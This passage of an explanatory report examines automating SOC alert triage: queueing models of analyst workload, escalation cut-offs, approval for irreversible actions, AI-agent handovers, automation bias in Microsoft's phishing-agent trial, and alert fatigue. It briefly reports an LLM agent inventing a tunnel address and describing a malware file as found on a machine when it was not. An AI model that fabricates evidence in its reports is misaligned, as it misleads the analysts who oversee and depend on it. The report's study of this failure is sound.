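The easy alerts made up 90% of the total but took only 2,700 of the 6,700 minutes. Automating them cuts the work from 14 eight-hour shifts a day to a little over eight, assuming the software makes no mistakes and needs no supervision. A manager who budgeted for a 90% cut would have one or two people doing the work of eight.

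The estimates by Casoria and colleagues show the same effect in a milder form. Low-severity cases make up 61% of the 208 that reach analysts each day but take only 31% of the hours. A SOC therefore needs working times for each kind of alert, not just the average, to predict how much work the software will save.

Average time per case, a common measure of an analyst's performance, also becomes misleading. In this example it rises from 6.7 to 40 minutes, although nobody is working more slowly. Targets set before the change would push analysts to spend less time on the cases that the software couldn't settle.

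### How long a case waits

Total hours don't determine how quickly someone looks at a case. Cases arrive irregularly, and an analyst who gets three in ten minutes can't use the quiet hour she had earlier. For one analyst who takes cases in order of arrival, when they arrive independently and at random, queueing theory gives the mean wait before she starts on a case as

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *S*.

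Here *S* is the mean time per case, *ρ* is utilisation (the share of the analyst's available time that cases take up), and *c* is the standard deviation of the case times divided by their mean. At 80% utilisation the first factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If cases take 40 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, *c* is 1 and the mean wait is 4 × 1 × 40 = 160 minutes. If the standard deviation is 80 minutes, the middle factor becomes 2.5 and the mean wait is 400 minutes. The table gives the mean wait in minutes at other levels of utilisation.

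| Utilisation | Spread equal to the mean | Spread twice the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 100 |
| 80% | 160 | 400 |
| 90% | 360 | 900 |
| 95% | 760 | 1,900 |

Casoria and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike finding that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move on from the first machine they had compromised. If cases take 40 minutes each, an analyst who is busy 80% of the time will often open a case after the intruder has moved on.

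Handling times are likely to vary widely once only hard cases remain. *RADAMS* (2021), a study of attacks that flood analysts with alerts, notes that in-depth analysis by second-tier staff can last from hours to months. Even a few such cases can cause long waits. If 99 out of 100 cases take half an hour and one takes 17 hours, the mean is still only 40 minutes, but the standard deviation is about two and a half times the mean and the average wait at 80% utilisation is over nine hours. A SOC can avoid most of this delay by moving any case that passes, say, 90 minutes to someone outside the queue.

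Some SOCs run close to full capacity on purpose. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), which draws on discussions with SOC managers at the US Army Research Lab, describes a centre where analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts, and alerts normally arrive at just below the rate they can handle in that time. In its model, a normal backlog was 1,175 alerts, and the acceptable average time was an hour. When alerts exceeded capacity, managers used the other 20% of the analysts' time, then some of their own, then called in extra staff.

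Running that close to capacity is tolerable when alerts are quick to handle. At 95% utilisation, with a spread in handling times equal to the mean, the average wait is 57 minutes in a queue of 3-minute alerts and almost 13 hours in a queue of 40-minute cases.

### What this means for staffing

Automation can shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on what the SOC does with the time it saves. Suppose one analyst handles the mix of easy and hard alerts from the earlier example and is busy 80% of the time, and the standard deviation of handling times for hard alerts equals their mean. Before automation, an alert waits about 98 minutes. If software removes the easy alerts and she keeps the same share of the hard ones, she is busy 48% of the time and the wait falls to 37 minutes. If the SOC instead cuts staff until the remaining analysts are busy 80% of the time again, the wait rises to 160 minutes.

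So a SOC that wants hard cases to get a prompt look must leave analysts some idle time. If a manager fills that time with more alerts, the next case has to wait. If the spread of case times grows from one to two times the mean, the SOC must lower utilisation from 80% to about 62% to keep the wait at 160 minutes, which takes 30% more staff for the same work.

Sharing a queue helps too. If case times average 40 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, whose spread equals its mean, a case waits an average of 71 minutes when two analysts share a queue at 80% utilisation, and 22 minutes when five do. Dividing cases by speciality loses part of this advantage. If only one analyst can handle cloud logins, those cases wait for that analyst even when four colleagues are free.

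The ten-person SOC with AIDA's 34 hours of daily work would use 88% of the time it had for alerts. With two people on shift sharing a queue, the mean wait would exceed two hours. This estimate is optimistic because the formula treats alerts as independent, while real attacks and software updates produce many at once.

A SOC needs its own arrival rates and working times to use these formulas, and its existing records may be enough. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes a queueing model that estimates the number of staff and the load on each from event timestamps alone, typically with errors of 4% to 9%. The model was tested on software vulnerability records and IT service tickets, so its accuracy on SOC cases could differ. Timestamps can also overstate working time, because a case that stays open for six hours may have taken 20 minutes of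 work.

### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest escalation policy is a fixed score above which every alert goes to a person. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 against one that they derived from costs:

*t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, *t* is 1/11, or 9.1%. This formula counts the cost of a review only when the alert is harmless, which hardly matters when a miss costs thousands of times as much as a review. It also leaves out attacks that the analyst fails to recognise. With a $60 review and a $200,000 miss, the formula gives a cut-off of about 1 in 3,300, a fifth lower than the cut-off of 1 in 2,700 for analysts who catch 80% of attacks.

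They ran two classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the 0.5 cut-off missed 27,400 attacks and escalated 12,034 harmless records, while the cost-based cut-off missed 77 and escalated 18,007. With logistic regression, switching from the 0.5 cut-off to the cost-based one reduced misses from 23,693 to 2,286 but increased false escalations from 12,959 to 20,396. Raising the logistic regression cut-off to 0.7, to imitate an analyst who acts only on high confidence, increased misses to 32,490.

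The direction of these results is convincing, but the size is hard to interpret. The cost-based version also corrected the classifiers' probabilities, so the test doesn't separate the effect of better probabilities from that of the lower cut-off. No analyst took part, and the simulation didn't limit how many alerts people could review. An added safety rule escalated alerts scoring between 0.45 and 0.55 even if they fell below the cut-off, but it could never apply because every score in that range is above the cut-off of 0.091. When misses are especially harmful, the doubtful alerts are the ones near the cut-off, and a score near 50% is already high enough to escalate.

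Fixed criteria can also be specific to each kind of alert. In CORTEX, one workflow escalates a pair of logins more than 500 miles apart if nobody could have travelled that far in the time between them. Another requires at least three abnormal triggers on a login to online software. If any workflow escalates, the alert goes to a person. Analysts can read and correct criteria like these more easily than a score. But Wei and colleagues class both harmless alerts and those with insufficient evidence as "non-actionable". A SOC that adopts the design should send alerts with insufficient evidence to people, or at least leave them open.

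A stricter version of this policy allows no misses on past alerts and then closes as many harmless ones as possible. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tried this at a large company's SOC. A language-model agent followed written triage instructions, and a second process kept rewriting them. The second process accepted a final version only if, in a sample of 100 alerts, the agent closed none that analysts had escalated. If no version qualified, every alert went to a person. They then tested the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind. The last column is calculated from their published averages over three runs.

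| Kind of alert | Attacks in the later test | Share caught | Share of harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious process on a machine | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Theft of password hashes | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

A perfect record on past alerts didn't guarantee one later. For suspicious processes, the agent missed about 12 of 60 attacks. Some past samples were also too small to support much confidence. The password hash sample had eight attacks, and an agent that catches all eight could still miss about 30% of such attacks in the long run. The labels were the analysts' earlier decisions, so an attack they had wrongly closed would count as harmless.

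None of these cut-offs depends on how many cases are already waiting. In the REFINE test, the same requirement left analysts with two-thirds of the harmless phishing alerts and almost none of the harmless alerts about attackers' servers. A cut-off that gives two analysts 50 cases on a quiet day can give the same two analysts 600 on the Monday after a merger.

### Ranking to capacity

A SOC that ranks alerts and works down the list always gets a queue that fits the hours its analysts have. Ghifiardi and Rachman also require that at most 10% of the alerts selected for review be harmless. They compared three ways of ranking 74,909 alerts from the telecommunications company, all with analysts' verdicts: an anomaly detector called an isolation forest, a neural network that had learned to reproduce harmless alerts, and a policy trained with rewards. The alerts had only 503 distinct combinations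 of the recorded features, so many had the same score, and the researchers ranked groups of identical alerts instead.

For the top 32 groups, all three methods stayed within the limit, with 4.1%, 0.7% and 0% harmless alerts respectively. The third method stayed at zero for up to 299 groups, which held about 11,000 alerts, but it left out about 70% of the 37,205 real threats in the data. Limiting the share of harmless alerts reduces wasted work but doesn't protect against missed attacks. The limit would also be unworkable at a normal base rate. Half of the alerts in this data were real, whereas 92% of AIDA's escalations in the 4,000-alert example would be false. A SOC that allowed only 10% harmless alerts there would have to leave real attacks unread.

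There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. The SIEM's own category for each alert separated threats from harmless alerts almost perfectly, so a rule using only that field might have done as well as the detectors. The third method also did no better than chance when Ghifiardi and Rachman scored alerts one by one, which they attribute to tied scores and to the rewards it was trained on. Their more useful finding is that the two anomaly detectors chose entirely different groups for their top 32, although both used the same features. When the list is short, the choice of ranking method can determine which attacks analysts see.

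Older work treats selecting alerts as a planning problem. The review by Ndichu and colleagues lists a 2019 study that chose alerts in two steps to fit analysts' capacity. The study ran only in simulation and assumed that threats stay the same, but real attackers can adapt to a ranking. If an intruder learns that the SOC reads only the top 50 alerts and that failed logins score low, he can guess passwords slowly and keep his alerts out of the top 50. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models this as a game between a defender, who chooses which alerts to investigate, and an attacker, who chooses which attacks to make. Each side's policy may include chance, and a learning program repeatedly works out a good response to each. The paper tests this method on intrusion and fraud detection. A SOC can apply the basic idea without the mathematics by reviewing a few randomly chosen alerts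 from below the cutoff each day.

Ranking also hides a shortage of staff, because the queue looks the same length every day. On the Monday after the merger, analysts may still open 50 cases, but the fifty-first is much more likely to be an attack than it was the week before. Recording the estimated value of the first unread case makes the shortage visible.

### Learned deferral

The policies above assume that every analyst is equally able to settle every case. Learned deferral instead trains a model on past cases to predict when a person would do better than the software, and sends only those cases to people. In the cost rule, this means estimating *d* for each kind of alert and each reviewer instead of using 0.8 throughout.

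The difference matters for novel cases because an analyst may be no better than the software at judging an unfamiliar alert. For the 3CX alerts, *d* was close to zero for an analyst who could check only the signature and the virus scan, and much higher for one who could reverse-engineer the program. A good deferral policy would have sent the alerts to the reverse engineer, even at several times the cost.

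For SOC alerts, most of the evidence comes from related problems. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system that learns where to place each alert in the queue, using features of the alert and the queue and a reward based on the analysts' eventual findings. Ndichu and colleagues also describe work by Kim and Dán (2022) that chooses which alerts to ask analysts about so that their answers improve the ranking most. It needed about a third as many labels, though this was shown only in simulation. Neither is a tested model of which cases a particular analyst will get right.

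Such a model would need data that few SOCs have. Analysts' verdicts exist only for the alerts that reached them, and their mistakes stay hidden unless someone later discovers the attack. The estimates would also change with the workload. If a long queue makes analysts hurry and *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, each review is worth half as much, yet a model trained on quieter months would keep sending them cases. Until better data exists, a SOC can do a rough version by hand by listing who has settled each kind of case before and sending new ones to that person.

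### Approval for actions that are hard to reverse

Security software can also act on its verdicts, by locking an account or wiping a machine. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions, and many SOCs require approval for certain actions regardless of the software's confidence. Whether an action should need approval depends on how much harm it would do if mistaken and how much an attacker would gain from the delay.

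Suppose the software is 95% sure that an intruder is using the payroll clerk's account. If it is wrong, ending her session costs perhaps $15 of her time. The expected harm is 75 cents, so a $60 review isn't worthwhile. Wiping one of the company's build servers by mistake might cost $500,000, so at the same confidence the expected harm is $25,000. A $60 review that would catch the mistake is then well worthwhile, unless the intruder would do more than about $26,000 of damage while the request waits.

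Often the software can take a temporary step, such as disconnecting a server from the network, and leave a permanent one, such as wiping it, to a person. But an action that is easy to undo can still disrupt work while it lasts. An administrator could have lifted the block on the 3CX app in minutes, yet one call centre lost a day of calls to it. A SOC therefore needs to list the systems where even a temporary stop requires approval, and to name someone who can approve one at night.

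Approval requests should have their own route to a person. If they join the ordinary queue behind 40-minute cases, they will wait 160 minutes on average for an analyst who is busy 80% of the time. Requests that take five minutes to review can go first without delaying the other cases much, if they are rare.

Closing an alert is also hard to reverse in practice, because nobody may look at it again. This supports the common rule that a person must review every verdict, but the rule removes much of the saving. If approving each of the 900 easy closures takes one minute instead of three, the work falls by 27%, compared with 40% when the software closes them alone. SOCs therefore have a strong financial incentive to drop the rule. In simulations by Casoria and colleagues, under their most favourable assumptions about uncertainty, a SOC using the most accurate models could justify set-up spending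 of about 10% of its baseline operating costs. With full autonomy, the figure rose to between 80% and 90%, though the model counted no losses from missed attacks.

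## Hand the case over without steering the analyst wrong

An analyst who opens an escalated case usually starts with what the software wrote about it. A good handover saves her from repeating the software's searches, but a misleading one can leave her worse off than if she had only the raw alert.

### What the handover should contain

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes a real alert from the SOC of a large university. On 6 July 2026, a machine on the campus network contacted a web address made up of four common words followed by trycloudflare.com. Such addresses belong to Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a program on an internal machine. Students often run these tunnels for their own projects, but the hacking group BlueAlpha has used them to control malware. The alert ended with a request for the SOC to "investigate and remediate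 appropriately".

Suppose a security agent investigates this alert and passes it to an analyst. The table uses invented findings to compare a poor handover with a better one.

| | Poor handover | Better handover |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and its source | The machine contacted known attacker infrastructure. | A network sensor recorded one connection to the tunnel address at 14:01 UTC (record attached). The device register lists the machine as a student's laptop. |
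| Searched for and not found | There was no other suspicious activity. | The SIEM holds no other connection from this laptop to a tunnel address between 6 June and 6 July (query attached). |
| Could not be checked | Nothing listed | The program that opened the tunnel is unknown, because the university has no monitoring software on students' laptops. |
| Proposed verdict | Malicious, 92% confidence | Unresolved. Students often run tunnels, but nothing shows who started this one. |
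| Action waiting | Investigate and remediate. | Ask the student whether she started a tunnel. If she didn't, disconnect the laptop. Nobody has blocked anything yet. |

Most of the poor version could be true and still mislead. Attackers do use tunnel addresses, but a hurried reader may mistake this fact about the service for a fact about the laptop. "No other suspicious activity" could describe a search of thirty days or of ten minutes. The better version gives the query and its dates, so the analyst can judge whether the search would have found anything. It also includes the fact that the laptop is still connected and what the agent couldn't find out, which is where the analyst should start.

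The analyst should receive the original records along with the summary. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or got facts wrong. An analyst can't find an omission by reading the summary more carefully. The model's account of its own reasoning can't replace the records either. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research showing that such accounts often don't match the computation that produced the answer.

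The proposed verdict can do harm even if the rest of the handover is sound. People tend to accept a machine's verdict with less checking than they would give the same case unaided, a tendency called automation bias. Microsoft measured something close to it in a randomised trial of its own product.

### Microsoft's trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent. He recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious according to expert reviewers. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

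- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, and saw its verdict and explanation for every email.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to study. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached a plausible explanation. For a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, he reused the agent's explanation of why a genuine Microsoft 365 email was harmless. In each Aware analyst's queue, one attack was labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email was labeled "malicious". The other 23 verdicts were correct. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of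 its harmless verdicts were right, which was true of their queues. Analysts who worked in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. By the published times, they found one about every four minutes, compared with every 25 minutes without it. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to a shorter queue, which contained only the emails the agent had flagged, and the other 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

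Every analyst in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had reviewed only the flagged ones and the agent had closed the rest. The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Bono says Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples are close to 80% for both precision and recall, and at that accuracy the gain falls to 5.0 times. If 20% of the reported emails are malicious, instead of the 12% in his sample, it falls further, to 3.1 times.

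Attacks found per minute is also a lenient measure, because attacks that the agent wrongly closes don't lower the score. Bono's formula includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that wrongly closed nine out of ten attacks would score as well as one that closed none, provided analysts confirmed the remaining attacks as quickly.

Bono measured recall separately. The Control group caught 79% of attacks. With an agent at 80% recall, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails would have caught 70%. After adjusting for experience, he estimates that recall fell by 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and he concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial was too small to show that, since judging by the published p-value, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8.

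### What a wrong verdict did to the analysts

The planted mistakes show how the verdicts affected analysts' judgement. The table gives the share of their decisions that were correct for each kind of email.

| Email | Aware (verdict shown) | Control (no verdict) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent's verdict right | 88% | 82% |
| Attack, agent's verdict wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent's verdict right | 86% | 65% |
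| Harmless, agent's verdict wrong | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17% (9 of 52) for analysts who saw no verdict. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. But correct verdicts on harmless emails helped, because analysts without them called about a third of those emails malicious.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono also found that the Aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails, and he concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. His conclusion is plausible, but each analyst saw only one harmless email wrongly labeled malicious, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

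The verdict may not have caused all the extra misses. In the Aware group's queues, the mislabelled attack always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the Control group it could come anywhere. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono's table of errors compares only the other two groups. His planted explanations also had no obvious contradictions, so an agent's real mistakes may be easier to spot.

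Some deference was also reasonable. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. If a "not malicious" verdict is right 95% of the time, agreeing without opening the email earns 0.95 points on average and disagreeing earns 0.2. But these averages may not hold for a new kind of phishing email, even though the analyst would see the same verdict and the same kind of explanation.

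### Should anyone review what the agent calls harmless?

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless, and no analyst sees them. Bono supports this, arguing that showing analysts those emails has little benefit because they mostly agree with the agent. This conclusion suits the vendor, but closing the emails automatically does save time.

In his own figures, analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it covered, while analysts who saw no verdict caught 83%. If the verdict makes the review less effective, the SOC could hide the verdict instead of dropping the review.

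Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, to a SOC whose agent has 80% precision and recall. The agent flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks. It calls the other 880 harmless, although 24 of them are attacks. These are rough estimates for the 880, using the error rates and working times from the trial:

| What the SOC does with the 880 | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
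|---|---|---|---|
| Closes them unseen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews them with the verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Reviews them without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Analysts should still review the flagged emails first. They could review all 120 in about six hours and confirm about 84 attacks, whereas the review without verdicts takes 35 hours to find 20 attacks. A SOC with no spare hours can't do the review without verdicts in full.

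Whether a SOC with spare hours should do it depends on the harm a missed email causes. If a junior analyst reviews the 880 emails at $59 an hour, and a mid-level analyst at $78 an hour then spends ten minutes on each of the 320 the junior calls malicious, the total is about $6,200. That is just over $300 for each attack found, if the second analyst recognises them all. This is cheap if one missed phishing email in a hundred leads to a $200,000 loss, but expensive if only one in ten thousand does.

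The estimate of 20 attacks is probably too high. In the trial, 20% of the emails were malicious, but in this pile fewer than 3% are, so analysts are more likely to suffer alert fatigue. Seniority may not help much. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than the rest. Bono thinks this is because juniors handle more reported email in their daily work.

If the screen hides the verdict only for unflagged emails, analysts will soon work out what a missing verdict means. A pending action such as "disconnect the laptop" also reveals the verdict. A SOC could hide both the verdict and the proposed action for every case in a mixed queue until the analyst has recorded her own judgement, then show them and send any disagreement to a second person. This is a cognitive forcing function, which *Engaging with AI* (2025) defines as an intervention that interrupts automatic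 reasoning at the moment of decision. Bono didn't test this arrangement, and it would be too slow for an intrusion in progress, where the analyst needs to see the proposed action at once.

For a SOC that can't review everything, Conklin and colleagues propose keeping a record of every case the software handles and making people review a sample. They also suggest showing a busy operator only the riskiest step of the software's reasoning. Their design is for submarine crews, and they have not tested it.

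### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied handovers in ordinary work, where analysts could ignore the agent. Two doctoral students joined a university's SOC as Tier 1 analysts, learned the job and built an agent they call the Companion. It retrieves a ticket, looks up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the machine involved, traces the machine to its owner and drafts a closing report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. Its language models run inside the university, so sensitive records never leave the network.

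During the last four months of the fourteen-month study, other experienced analysts could use the Companion on real tickets. Six did, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets the researchers examined. Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's draft in 98 closing reports (91%), including 35 where they kept the text essentially unchanged. They accepted its judgement less often, keeping the proposed verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and the recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they recommended no action but often kept nearly all of the investigation.

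The next table compares the draft verdicts with the final ones, as worked out from the published counts.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In the seven outright disagreements, the Companion proposed "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of them a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a computer's public address. Because a known malware file uses such services, the alert linked to it as background. The Companion reported the file as if it had been on the machine. The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the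 traffic matched a malicious pattern, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

Analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, and whenever they reversed a "malicious" verdict, they chose a milder one. Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that the analysts did not trust the Companion too much. But the study can't show whether they would have caught a wrong benign verdict. All 38 may have been right, but nobody reinvestigated them independently. Microsoft's trial found that wrong benign verdicts did the most damage.

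Many of the changes analysts made to uncertain verdicts relied on local knowledge. Of the 26 tickets they changed from uncertain to benign, 15 were Cloudflare tunnel alerts. The analysts knew that students often run tunnels, but the Companion had no tool for finding that out. The analysts were probably right in most cases, but a tunnel run by an intruder would raise the same alert. The closing reports also left out the Companion's stated doubt, so a colleague reading one later would not know about it.

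### Evidence that is quick to check

Correct findings alone did not persuade the analysts to use the Companion. At first, it reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating the queries by hand. On 28 May, the researchers changed the software so that each lookup also captured an image of the page it came from. Between then and the end of July, analysts used the Companion on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the images in 95 of their reports. In the last four weeks of the deployment, they used it on about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

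An analyst can check such an image in seconds because it comes from the original service. The Companion's model could write only text, so although it could invent findings in writing, it could not fabricate an image. The images may not explain the whole increase, since analysts were also getting used to the tool and writing their own instructions for it. They kept a median of 98.2% of a draft's text when they had written the instructions themselves, compared with 69.8% when they used the original ones. This shows that the drafts suited them better, but it doesn't measure whether the findings were more accurate.

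The researchers found one invented piece of evidence, a tunnel address that the Companion named in the text but that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked like any other finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. If every claim in a handover must link to a record, an invented claim like this stands out because it has no link.

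Images don't prove that the agent ran the right search. In one case, an analyst saw that the Companion had searched only one type of log, and could correct it because the image of the empty result showed the query's scope. On 12 tickets, analysts had to find the device, user or content of the traffic themselves because the Companion's searches had returned nothing.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. In interviews, one analyst put the saving at half, another at about 40% and the third at ten minutes a ticket. The software recorded how long tickets took with the Companion, but nobody had timed them without it, so the estimate relies on the analysts' own judgment.

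| Analyst | Median minutes with the Companion | Analyst's estimate by hand, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 |
| A3 | 7.6 | About 15, or up to 60 for a novel ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and if they chose easy ones, it saved less time than the figures suggest. A5's median was more than twice the estimate for a routine ticket. The figures support some time saving for two of the three, but not a precise percentage, and they provide little evidence about novel cases.

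### How much explanation analysts can use

Reading and checking an agent's explanation also takes effort, which Singh and Mulgund (2025) call "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. The twelve threat analysts, detection engineers and security chiefs they interviewed described spending less effort on raw alerts and more on the software's confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where its data came from. Their trust in the software also rose and fell in cycles.

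The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports 32 interviews. According to a note at the end, AI wrote it and university staff edited it. The larger number may refer to later interviews, but the article names no paper, so twelve is the better-supported figure. Interviews can show that explanation load exists, but not how many minutes it takes. In *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, Sivesind (2026) reports that a survey of 856 professionals by ISC2, a security training and certification body, also points to a shift towards verifying AI output.

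*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 people and 24 interviews on which explanations analysts find usable. During triage, analysts wanted a short summary, the specific suspicious items and the next step. They had little use for charts of how much each feature contributed to a score. For a failed login, a typical explanation tool highlights the words "invalid user" and "admin" in the log. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that an analyst would learn more from being told that the same address tried several machines, that "admin" is not a valid account on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign.

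Analysts' needs also differed by tier. Tier 1 wanted brief summaries, Tier 2 wanted a timeline connecting related alerts, and Tier 3 wanted to see how the model had reached its score. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend showing a short view first, with more detail on request. They report that a layered display like this cut average triage time from 4.1 minutes to 3.3 in a pilot, but they don't say how many people took part or how accurate the participants' decisions were.

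Analysts may prefer explanations that do not help them decide correctly. Participants told Rastogi and colleagues that they would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but Bono's planted mistakes also came with explanations that seemed relevant. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 139 people with security knowledge who had to decide whether to block web domains. The explanations did not improve their performance, and participants reported trusting the system less after using them.

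In simulated triage, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed analysts towards either too much reliance or lasting scepticism, according to *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*. A SOC can test its own layout by recording analysts' judgements before and after they read the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment that logged changes in judgement automatically. If the SOC includes some past cases where the agent was wrong, it can count how many correct judgements the explanation reversed.

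The rules for overriding the software also affect how often analysts override it. Singh and Mulgund found that analysts consider whether they could defend a decision under later scrutiny, and the University at Buffalo describes organisations that require formal documentation when someone overrides the AI. If agreeing requires no documentation, a tired analyst has a reason to agree. A SOC can remove that incentive by asking for the same short note whether the analyst agrees or disagrees. The note would name the record that settled the question.

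## Watch for fatigue and missed signals

Even a good handover is of little use to an analyst who has stopped paying attention. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term that covers three problems that develop at different speeds. An analyst can learn over weeks to dismiss a certain alert as meaningless, and a night's sleep won't change that. Her attention can fade within an hour of repetitive checking and recover after a break. The job as a whole can also wear her out over months, and reducing alert noise alone may not fix that.

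### Habituation to false alarms

An analyst who has checked the same alert two hundred times and found nothing has good reason to expect nothing the next time, so she looks less closely. If she misses an attack, she may not find out for months.

In 2013, intruders stole customers' card data from the retailer Target. A newly installed tool had detected their malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, which is plausible but a guess.

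The study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives. One survey respondent gave the same proportion, reporting one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in every 200.

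Many of the alerts that analysts call false are technically correct. One interviewee called them "benign triggers", meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Other alerts come from crude rules. One customer sold folding tables, and each sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form. The rule reacted to the phrase because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would look much the same.

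This distinction may explain a contradiction in the research. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the practitioners interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a significant problem. Perhaps they didn't count benign triggers as false. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was wrong in their SOCs, so views on false positives may also depend on who is asked.

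Both studies relied on what people reported, whereas Layman and Roden (2023) measured performance in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. One group of participants judged simulated alerts that were false 50% of the time, and the other judged alerts that were false 86% of the time. The group with more false alarms worked more slowly and had lower precision, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

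The lower precision is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because precision falls as the share of false alerts rises, even if people judge each alert equally well. Suppose people in both groups recognise 80% of attacks and mistake 30% of harmless alerts for attacks. Their precision would be 73% when half the alerts are false and 30% when 86% are. The experiment therefore gives little support for the idea that false alarms make people miss attacks, at least over one session. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) even suggest that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. But the experiment's 86% is far below the false-alarm rate in many SOCs, and one session can't reproduce months of exposure.

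Literature reviews can't settle the question either. The 2025 review of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* collects existing research. Ndichu and colleagues, who build on it, describe it as organised around when software should automate tasks, assist analysts or collaborate with them. Only a small part of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' own review came from working SOCs.

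### Long watches and rare attacks

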